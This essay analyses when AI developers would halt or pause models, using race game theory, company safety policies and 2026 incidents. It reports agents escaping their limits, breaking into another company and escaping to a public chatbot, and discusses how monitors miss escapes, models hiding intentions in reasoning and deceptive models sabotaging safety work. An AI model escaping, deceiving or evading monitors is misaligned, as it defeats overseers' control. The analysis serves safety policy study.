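Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 podcast interview that nobody should be confident that a developer would stop using its AI after seeing it try to escape (Consistently Candid, *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*).

A developer might carry on after catching a model trying to escape. Because the attempt was stopped, managers can take it as proof that the safeguards work. They can also blame it on a badly written task or a fault in the test. The model may also earn most of the company's money.

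Events in 2026 support his view for the first few weeks, but less so afterwards. In May and June, staff at OpenAI saw agents getting past their limits, and the runs continued. By the time OpenAI stopped them in July, the agents had broken into another company, which had already disclosed the intrusion publicly. Harm had become more likely, and OpenAI's share of it had grown.

In September OpenAI reacted to a smaller incident, pausing work on its best models after one agent escaped to a public chatbot, with no known damage on the scale of July. This is the best evidence against Shlegeris. But the July attack had already made another escape much more harmful to OpenAI, and a developer without that history might have behaved as OpenAI did in May.

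The developers also gave up less than Shlegeris had in mind. The models OpenAI locked away or abandoned were not on sale, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models during its own pauses. In the cases OpenAI has explained, the agents broke out to finish a task or improve a score, which is easier to dismiss as a fault than an attempt to escape their overseers would be. No developer is known to have withdrawn its main product because the model tried to escape, so his question remains open for that hardest case.

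### Can junior staff stop dangerous work?

Some organisations do stop on weak evidence many times a day. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what it called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes one example, flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck can suspend flying at once without asking a superior, and has a duty to do so if something looks wrong. The navy does not punish a sailor whose alarm proves false, and often praises one who was right.

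This changes most of the terms in the decision rule. The person who sees the sign can act on it, so no manager has to relay it. That person loses almost nothing by raising a false alarm. The deck crew could die in a crash, so they bear much of the harm. A stop also disrupts the ship's work very little, because a pilot whom the crew waves off can usually circle and try again a few minutes later.

NASA had a weaker version of this. Its officials encouraged people to report new problems right up to the launch, and on the day before the accident they told everyone on the mission management team to call if any arose. Yet Boisjoly could object to the launch but not stop it, and he testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

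AI developers meet some of the carrier's conditions. They lose little by halting a single test run, and OpenAI's staff have done so within hours. OpenAI's rule that teams must pause if they cannot dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA usually did. The deadline matters because in September the run went on for hours after a person had begun reviewing the escape. OpenAI also plans to settle who may pause such work, which would remove the confusion of June if the people reading the alerts are among those allowed to pause it.

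AI developers also lack other conditions found on an aircraft carrier. Pausing the training of a frontier model can set a developer back weeks in the race, so nobody will treat a pause as routinely as a pilot's second approach to landing. Developers' staff do not work beside the danger as a deck crew does, and much of the harm from their mistakes would fall on strangers. It is also unclear what happens to staff who raise an alarm, and the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring say that nothing changed.

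The political scientist Scott Sagan criticised research on high reliability in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, which seemed to have an excellent record, and found a series of near-accidents. He argued that organisations have strong reasons to hide such events, even from themselves, and so fail to learn from them. A good record may therefore be partly due to luck, as it was for the shuttle's first 24 flights.

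Even a company that copied the carrier exactly would lack its crew's experience. Sailors watch thousands of landings and learn what a bad approach looks like. Nobody has comparable experience with a developer's newest model, so a junior engineer with full authority to halt it would still have to decide whether a strange result was a flaw or merely unfamiliar.

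## How does a rival change the decision to stop?

A developer that halts its best model for two months loses little if its competitors halt theirs too, but it may fall behind if they carry on. Each developer therefore has to guess what the others will do before deciding whether to halt.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each have a model with a flaw that can be corrected. Each chooses whether to stop and repair its model or continue with the flaw, without knowing the other's choice. The table uses invented numbers to show what each outcome is worth to one developer. The numbers are the same for the other.

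| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 6 | 1 |
| Developer continues | 8 | 3 |

Two developers deciding whether to stop face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival stops, a developer gets 8 by continuing and 6 by stopping too. If the rival continues, the developer gets 3 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Continuing is better in both cases, so both developers continue and get 3 each, although they would each get 6 if both stopped.

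Now suppose both developers grow more afraid of their own models. The value of racing ahead alone with a flawed model falls from 8 to 5, because it might end in disaster. Each developer then does best to stop if it expects its rival to stop, but still does best to continue if it expects its rival to continue. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will stop if it is sure enough that the other will.

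If q is the probability that the rival stops, stopping is worth 6q + 1(1 − q) and continuing is worth 5q + 3(1 − q). Stopping is better only if q is above two-thirds. Two developers who each think the other is 60% likely to stop would both continue.

If a developer fears its own model, the 3 should also be lower, since continuing alongside its rival still means running a flawed model. If the 3 becomes 2, the developer needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will stop. If it falls below 1, stopping is best whatever the rival does. So a developer with enough evidence about its own model can decide without knowing anything about its rival's plans.

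At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). These answers fit both games, because in each a developer prefers both sides stopping to both continuing. The games differ in what a developer would do once it was sure its rivals had stopped, which neither man was asked.

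States might face the same choice over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar table, also a prisoner's dilemma, to represent the view that a country must race. They reject this view, arguing that its supporters underestimate the risks, may overestimate the prize, and overlook how one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

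### When would two frightened developers stop?

Fudenberg and Koh, two economists, study a race between two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each stops for good. The firms' progress could cause a disaster that would permanently end both their profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

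A firm gains by continuing as long as another year of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that year's risk of disaster. Suppose progress would raise a firm's profits by 10% a year if it had no rival. The firm would stop once the annual risk passed about 10%. If progress would also win customers from an equally advanced rival, adding another 10% to profits, the firm would continue until the risk passed about 20%.

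If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past that point. Each knows that if it stops there, the other will notice and have no reason to continue alone.

In practice, a firm takes time to learn that its rival has stopped. Meanwhile, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger remains because the other is still racing. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes because each expects the other to keep racing. With a shorter delay, both stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they tend to race somewhat too far before stopping.

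The delay in noticing a rival's stop would have to be very long to cause an endless race by itself. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if their unit of time is a year, racing leads to disaster after one year on average, but an endless race is possible only if a stop goes unnoticed for more than 15 years on average. AI companies would surely learn of a rival's stop sooner.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. A firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Suppose news of a stop takes two years on average in the same example. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

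- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race until disaster.
- Above 17%, it pays a firm to stop first and hope that its rival follows.

These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example. If racing led to disaster after 20 months on average instead of 12, a firm would need to be about 38% confident in its rival before it stopped first. Developers that expect disaster to come later need more trust in one another.

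Somewhat faster news about a rival can also make stopping harder, while much faster news can make it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news that one firm has stopped takes three years to reach the other, they can both stop on an agreed date. If it takes one year, that plan fails, because each would rather keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. If it takes three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will soon follow.

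A stop in this model is permanent, whereas a developer that pauses for repairs intends to resume. If its rival keeps racing, the developer therefore loses less by pausing than by stopping permanently. But the rival also learns less from a pause, because the developer may be racing again within a couple of months.

### Why do more rivals and better information raise the risk?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman present the best-known model of an AI race, which they use to study how much safety developers would give up to win. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

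A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety. In the simplest case, nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Let n be the number of teams, and let their abilities be spread evenly between 0 and µ. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

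s = µ / (e × n).

If µ is at least e × n, the teams take every precaution, because skipping any would gain them too little. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ set to 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
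| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams raise the risk in all these cases. When teams don't know their rivals' abilities, each extra team makes the others less likely to win. A disaster caused by a team's own AI then seems less likely too, so the team gives up less by cutting corners. When everyone knows every team's ability, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, and extra teams tend to narrow that lead. (If each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can lower the risk, since the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to cut corners.)

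Extra teams also make it less likely that everyone will stop. If each of five developers independently had an 80% chance of stopping, all five would stop only about a third of the time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone.

The more hostile teams are to each other, the more they value winning and the more safety they sacrifice for it. Information about ability also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. If everyone knows every team's ability, the strongest team takes only as much care as it can without losing to the runner-up. That is why two hostile teams face a 25% risk when they know neither team's ability and a 52% risk when they know both.

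This can be consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that prompt news usually helps rivals stop, because the two models are about different kinds of news. A developer has less reason to race if it learns that its rival has stopped, but more if it learns that its rival is only weeks behind. A developer that wants others to follow its pause should therefore make the pause easy to check, but it may do harm by publishing how close the race is.

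In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams get only one attempt. If the winning AI is unsafe, nobody can halt it and repair it. Being able to correct the AI would turn some disasters into delays, but only if the teams took as much care as they do without that ability.

### Can correctability backfire?

People sometimes take more risk with a technology when it becomes safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how this could happen in a race between two states. Each state learns more about a dangerous technology over time. In every period, it can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the strongest version it can build. Using the strongest version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

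In one example, the states are only mildly hostile and one is slightly ahead. If the strongest version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster per use, neither state uses it. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use the strongest version they have.

Suppose engineers reduce the risk per use from 21% to 16%. If the other values in the example stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because states that used to wait no longer do. Even if engineers reduce the risk per use to 5%, the chance of disaster is just over 5%, which is still higher than the original 4%.

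Correctability could have the same effect. A developer that expects to be able to fix its model later might test it for two weeks instead of six, or give it internet access sooner. In the two-developer game, fear of a flawed model lowered the value of racing ahead from 8 to 5, which made it possible for both developers to stop. If they believe their models are easy to correct, that value may return to 8, which would put them back in a prisoner's dilemma.

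How much extra risk would cancel the gain? Let f be the share of dangerous flaws that people correct in time, and let m be the number of dangerous flaws that developers let into use. The expected harm is proportional to

m × (1 − f).

If correctability raises the corrected share from f₀ to f₁, the benefit disappears once m grows by a factor of (1 − f₀)/(1 − f₁).

In the earlier example with willing overseers, making the AI fully correctable instead of correctable half the time raised f from 0.16 to 0.33. Developers would cancel this gain if the number of dangerous flaws they let into use rose by about 24%. If the overseers stop the AI only one time in five, f rises from 0.04 to 0.08, and a rise of about 4% in flaws would cancel the gain. Correctability is therefore most likely to backfire where developers trust it but seldom use it.

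Developers don't have to be calculating for this to happen. Rendall and colleagues worry that if AI seems well aligned, governments, companies and the public will become complacent. They compare this with nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to act as though deterrence will never fail.

Correctability cannot backfire in this way if developers are already taking as much risk as they can. If a company already releases every model the day it finishes training, making its models easier to correct cannot lead it to release them sooner. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk, and that this point comes earlier when rivals are more hostile. The danger is greatest with cautious developers who are close to changing their minds, and with improvements that make them more confident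 without making their models much safer.

### Does a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

For governments, the prize may be military power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task) before China does. They accept the argument's assumptions but argue that these lead to the opposite conclusion.

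The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. Progress would have to be very fast, or other countries would catch up, and the AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The argument also assumes that governments understand all this and want above all to survive. On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman see three dangers for a country that races:

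- Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. They might spy on it, sabotage it or attack its data centres before it was finished.
- An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. The very rapid progress that would make it decisive also makes loss of control more likely.
- Whoever controlled the AI would have enormous power at home too, which might end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

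They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also known as the assurance game. Each state would rather they all held back, and would race only if it expected the others to. So a reliable way to check that nobody is building superintelligence could be enough to prevent a race.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race for a decisive military advantage, but it is less useful against more modest reasons for racing. A government may only want to stay generally ahead in technology, and a company may only want customers. Neither goal depends on superintelligence being decisive, so the argument gives these racers no new reason to hold back.

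The trust dilemma also depends on governments taking loss of control seriously. A government that believes its own AI is safe still sees racing ahead alone as the best outcome, and proof that its rival has stopped would only make racing more attractive.

Rendall and colleagues have doubts about the threat of attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the paper's writers find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage to stop a project. But they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, because states have risked nuclear war before to avoid a decisive shift in power. If so, the leader would be most likely to be attacked during a fast takeoff, when it might also most need to stop and repair its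 model.

### What does a lead buy?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for safety. He wrote that the country could give up part of a healthy lead to do alignment work when progress became dangerously fast.

The formal models give him some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, when everyone knows every team's ability, the leader's safety level equals its lead in ability divided by the enmity, or how much losing matters to the teams. With a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 if the enmity is 1, and 0.6 if it is 0.5.

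A lead also changes the two-developer game. Stopping alone is worth only 1 if it means losing the race. A developer that can finish its repair and still be ahead might value stopping alone at 4, more than the 3 it would get if both continued. If it also fears its own model, so that racing ahead is worth only 5, it should stop whatever its rival does. If it doesn't, and racing ahead is still worth 8, it should do the opposite of what its rival does. Each developer would then prefer that the other stop.

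A developer's lead may help to explain the pauses of 2026. Anthropic delayed training its next model while Google kept releasing new ones. In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, a developer that expected its rival to continue would continue too. But stopping in either game means giving up the race, whereas a developer with a large enough lead may be able to delay for six weeks and still be ahead.

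In a fast takeoff, the same lead in months is a much larger lead in capability. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path three months behind. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the rival's can. If that length doubles every month, the leader's model can handle tasks eight times as long. As long as the rival keeps to the same path, the leader can still stop for three months before the rival catches up, and it has a far more capable model in the meantime.

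The rival would also gain far more by stealing that model's weights, a factor of eight instead of 1.7, and the leader would then have no lead left to use for repairs. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A developer that plans to rely on its lead for safety therefore has to protect its weights first.

Being behind can also make a rival more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard waits if it is only moderately hostile or too far behind to win by cutting corners. If it is very hostile and close behind, it cuts corners because it expects to lose otherwise. Letting this second kind of rival catch up can make a disaster less likely, because it no longer needs to take that risk, but letting a rival that had been waiting catch up makes a disaster more likely, because it may now join the race. A leader that pauses would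 need to know which kind of rival it has.

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on the leader wanting to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would. They write that it has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that the plan assumes China would not attack first, and that a single country's control of superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home. A developer that raced to build its lead may find it hard to give up any of it, because the people who won the race by moving fast are still making the decisions.

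### How large are the leads?

If the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the company in front has little time to make repairs before a rival catches up. A three-month lead would allow two six-week rounds of correction, with almost no time left to notice that a repair had failed. The companies in second and third place are already behind, so they would fall further behind as soon as they paused.

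Open models shorten leads further. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify. A rival with the necessary chips can therefore start from the best open model, however weak its own is. A developer cannot count on a longer lead over such a rival than it has over that open model. If the open model turned out to have a serious flaw, nobody could recall every copy.

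The size of the gap between the United States and China matters less if only one of them is racing. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public statements and actions that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has also loosened its limits on chip exports several times, such as by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be an odd choice for a government set on winning a race.

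Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of China racing to build superintelligence come almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may gain from lighter regulation. However, public statements are weak evidence of what a government is planning in secret, and China could still follow closely without trying to win. They also warn that China may start to race if Americans keep acting as though it already has.

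If a developer refuses to stop because of China but its closest rival is another American company, the American government could impose a rule halting both companies without China's consent. That would remove most of the pressure on the developer, which would then be relying on America's lead over China rather than its own lead of a few weeks or months.

### What do people expect, and what do they do when they play it out?

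For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They put competition between developers or states among the five most severe risks. If organisations carried on as usual, they thought this competition had a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

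With practical safety measures in place, competition was no longer among the risks the experts rated above 10%, so they evidently thought such measures could reduce the risk. But these ratings are averages of personal judgements, and a financial loss of $100 billion is very different from the loss of control that a flawed superintelligence might cause.

Role-playing shows how people might behave when a rival is waiting for them to slow down. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, teams play governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and cybersecurity strongly affected which teams stayed ahead.

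Such games can reveal moves that a simple table leaves out, such as theft or a broken promise, but they are weak evidence of how often real overseers would stop. The designers decide what the players can do and how dangerous the technology is, and the players lose neither money nor their jobs if they pause. The findings also come from what the organisers noticed, and no comparison group played without a rival. The policy research organisation RAND has also run exercises on loss of control, but these are more useful for studying how officials respond to a crisis than for studying whether a company would stop before one.

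The most famous decision of this kind is in a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*. An oversight committee at a leading American company has to vote on whether to keep using a model that seems to be working against its makers, while a Chinese competitor is close behind. In one ending, the committee carries on and people eventually lose control to AI. In the other, it slows down and people keep control. The forecasters wrote both votes, so neither is evidence of how a real committee would decide. But the scene combines ambiguous evidence about the model, a short lead, and a rival that nobody on the committee expects to stop, which are the conditions that make stopping hardest in the two-developer game.

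## Can the decision to stop be made in advance?

A committee can decide in advance by adopting a stopping rule, a condition that, once met, either triggers a stop automatically or obliges someone to order one. The committee can then settle the question months before it might otherwise have to vote on a suspect model while a rival catches up, which is a very bad time to decide. Several AI developers now have such rules, but they can usually change them.

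### What does a stopping rule change?

People who write a rule in advance don't know which model it will apply to or how close to launch that model will be. They can weigh a delay against a disaster without a launch date of their own at stake.

A rule also shortens D, the time people need to decide. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to a particular test run, but it was apparently unclear who could end the run. With a rule, they would only have had to check whether the rule's condition for stopping was met. A manager who orders a stop under a rule also risks less standing with colleagues than one who acts on a hunch.

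A rule can also shift the burden of proof. In an earlier example, only about 15% of a monitor's alerts were real, so overseers who required at least a 20% chance that an alert was real ignored them all. Suppose staff must instead pause unless they can show that an alert is false. If they correctly dismiss 70% of the false alarms and wrongly dismiss 10% of the real ones, failing to dismiss an alert is evidence that it is real. About 35% of the remaining alerts are real, well above the overseers' threshold.

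The weakness is that whoever wrote the rule can usually rewrite it when it binds. Without a rule, overseers stop when the harm they expect to bear themselves, p × s × H, exceeds c, the cost of stopping. Let r be what they lose by breaking or dropping their own rule, through embarrassment, resignations or lawsuits. They now stop when

p × s × H + r > c.

In the earlier example, overseers who bore a tenth of the harm stopped only above a probability of 20%. If they would lose 5 by dropping the rule (r = 5), they stop above 15%. But if a close rival means they lose 60 by stopping instead of 20, the rule lowers the threshold only from 60% to 55%, so a rule that overseers can drop with little loss helps least when the race is closest.

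### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies in METR's first comparison, in 2024, set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or to automate AI research. The companies committed to testing whether their models were approaching these thresholds.

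Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained one of the clearest promises to stop. It sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company would pause training if its models became more powerful faster than it could put the safeguards in place. But Anthropic's own board could approve changes to the policy.

Anthropic weakened the promise in stages. In October 2024, it added a clause that let it lower its requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, leaving out theft by employees who already had access to systems that process model weights. About a week later, it announced that it was applying that level's protections to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the company for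 lowering the standard just before having to meet it.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

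Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to study the best models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could hardly provide some of the strongest safeguards alone.

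The first argument fits the two-developer game, where a developer that stops alone gets the worst outcome. Yet Anthropic could have seen this in 2023, when it already had rivals. The new condition also makes the promise weakest in a close race, which is when overseers are most likely to need it.

Some supporters of these policies never expected the promises to be unbreakable. They hoped companies would develop good habits and governments would later make those habits the legal minimum. A broken promise does less damage to that plan if the safety tests and reports continue.

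Anthropic paused higher-risk RL and delayed pretraining after version 3.0, even though it had dropped the promise. That is an encouraging sign about its managers, but without the old rule, outsiders have less basis for predicting what they will do next time.

### When can OpenAI lower its requirements?

Under the original version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would not release a model it rated above "medium" risk. OpenAI changed this rule in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

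The clause itself, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is narrower than that summary suggests. It applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but only on these conditions, which it also listed in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the risks.
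- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a second model with similar skills may add little risk. The condition makes less sense for a model that might act against its overseers, because each such model can fail independently. If one has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second with an independent 10% chance raises the total chance to 19%.

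OpenAI decides whether all four conditions are met. The public acknowledgement gives outsiders a chance to object, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

The framework did constrain OpenAI in August 2026, when, Axios reports, it required the company to slow work on Astra. OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had reached the critical level, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it "cannot rule out" this. The rule worked here even though OpenAI, which wrote it, could have changed it. But OpenAI also wrote the new security requirements and decided when it had met them.

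Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework to cover training as well as release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new version could be stricter, since the July attack exposed gaps in the old one. Companies need to be able to change their rules as they learn from incidents, but it is hard to allow such repairs without also letting a company remove a rule because it has become inconvenient.

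California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change the framework, but they must publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. This raises r, what a company loses by dropping a rule, but doesn't prevent the company from dropping it.

The law may not cover the framework that matters most inside a company, though. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, while some internal practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond them. A company might therefore weaken a voluntary promise without changing the document the law requires it to follow.

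### What would OpenAI's 30-minute rule catch?

The rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026 makes stopping the default. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

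The monitoring covers RL training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra. For Astra, it covers any use of the model with tools. OpenAI had not been monitoring the runs behind the July attack in this way, so a deadline would have achieved nothing without the wider monitoring.

The rule would have required the responders to pause the agents' run on 27 June, since they could hardly have shown that the scanning of OpenAI's network was a false alarm. But they might still have dismissed the scanning as part of the hacking test, because the rule depends on what staff count as a false alarm.

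In September, an agent's escape to a public chatbot tested the rule. A person was reviewing the escape within 20 minutes, so allowing another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the run should have ended within about 50 minutes. It continued for about two and a half hours. Either the alert did not start the 30-minute clock or staff missed the deadline. In some other cases, the monitor had rated an escape too low, and only an alert at the highest level triggers the duty to pause.

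The rule works best for flaws that lead to an obvious forbidden act. It would not catch a model that flatters its users, since flattery crosses no security boundary. It would also miss a model that behaves well until it has more freedom. Fortune notes that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company designs its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The detectors that look at internal activity may also help.

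The rule can also be too slow. If the system takes the full 30 minutes to issue an alert and staff take the full 30 minutes to review it, an agent has an hour to act, enough for about 160 actions at the average rate of the July attack. An automatic system could stop the run immediately and leave people to decide whether to restart it, but OpenAI leaves the pause to its staff. Staff may be able to stop a run over a manager's objections, but the rule gives no one outside OpenAI the power to overrule the company.

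### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Recursive self-improvement could pass a flaw from one model to the next. A flawed model that helps train its successor might write faulty code, choose misleading training data or deliberately shape the new model's goals. A waiting period gives people time to examine a model before it does that work.

In November 2026, Anthropic committed in advance to a limited pause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment from Amodei's essay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

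Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the wait would apply to a significantly more powerful model, with narrow exceptions for safety work, and that a government agency could extend it considerably. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

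Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. On what he calls the optimistic assumption that a takeoff would run through six more generations of Claude, six such waits would add only 12 weeks.

The next table shows how such waits could slow a series of six generations if the first takes 12 weeks to build and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before.

| Wait after each generation | Time for all six | Time for the sixth alone |
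|---|---|---|
| None | 35 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 14 days | 47 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 87 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 90 days | 112 weeks | 15 weeks |

A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. A fourteen-day wait adds about one-sixth to the length of generation one but doubles the length of generation six. However much AI speeds up the research, a new generation can't take less time than the wait. The table overstates the delay, though, because the previous model can continue the research while the new one waits.

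Fourteen days is also too short for a proper correction, because the six-week round assumed earlier includes three weeks of evaluation. A 60-day wait leaves time for one such round, and a 90-day wait for two. The developer could also delay a model longer if it found a flaw, but the rule does not require it to look for flaws or act on them.

The wait might catch a flaw that shows up in the first two weeks of testing. It would not have prevented the July attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and it does not apply to models still in training. It also lets a new model start on safety research immediately, which is risky because a deceptive model could sabotage the work meant to detect its flaws. The rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements and treating none of them as an advance.

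Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research, and that Amodei does not say who will check the 14 days or whether anyone will publish a log of how the company used the model. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." An agency that could enforce a 60-day wait would answer part of this objection. Someone would still have to distinguish safety work from capability work, which is often hard because a better way to train a model to obey may also make the model more useful.

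Amodei proposes a broader law that would prohibit developers from training or using a model above a certain capability unless they had safeguards to match. An agency would set the thresholds. The law could stop a dangerous model before its first forbidden act if the tests measured the right capability. It would not catch a flaw in a model that tested as too weak to be dangerous.

OpenAI's leaders published a related idea on the same day. They want limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and society could raise those limits as safety improves. Before moving up a level, a developer would have to show that people can see and understand what its model is doing. UA.News reports that OpenAI wants to measure intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that companies calculate it differently, so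 their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI has not proposed a numerical limit or said who would enforce one.

### Why do automatic halts work for stock markets?

Stock exchanges can halt trading without asking the traders. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A joint report by the two federal market regulators found that an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

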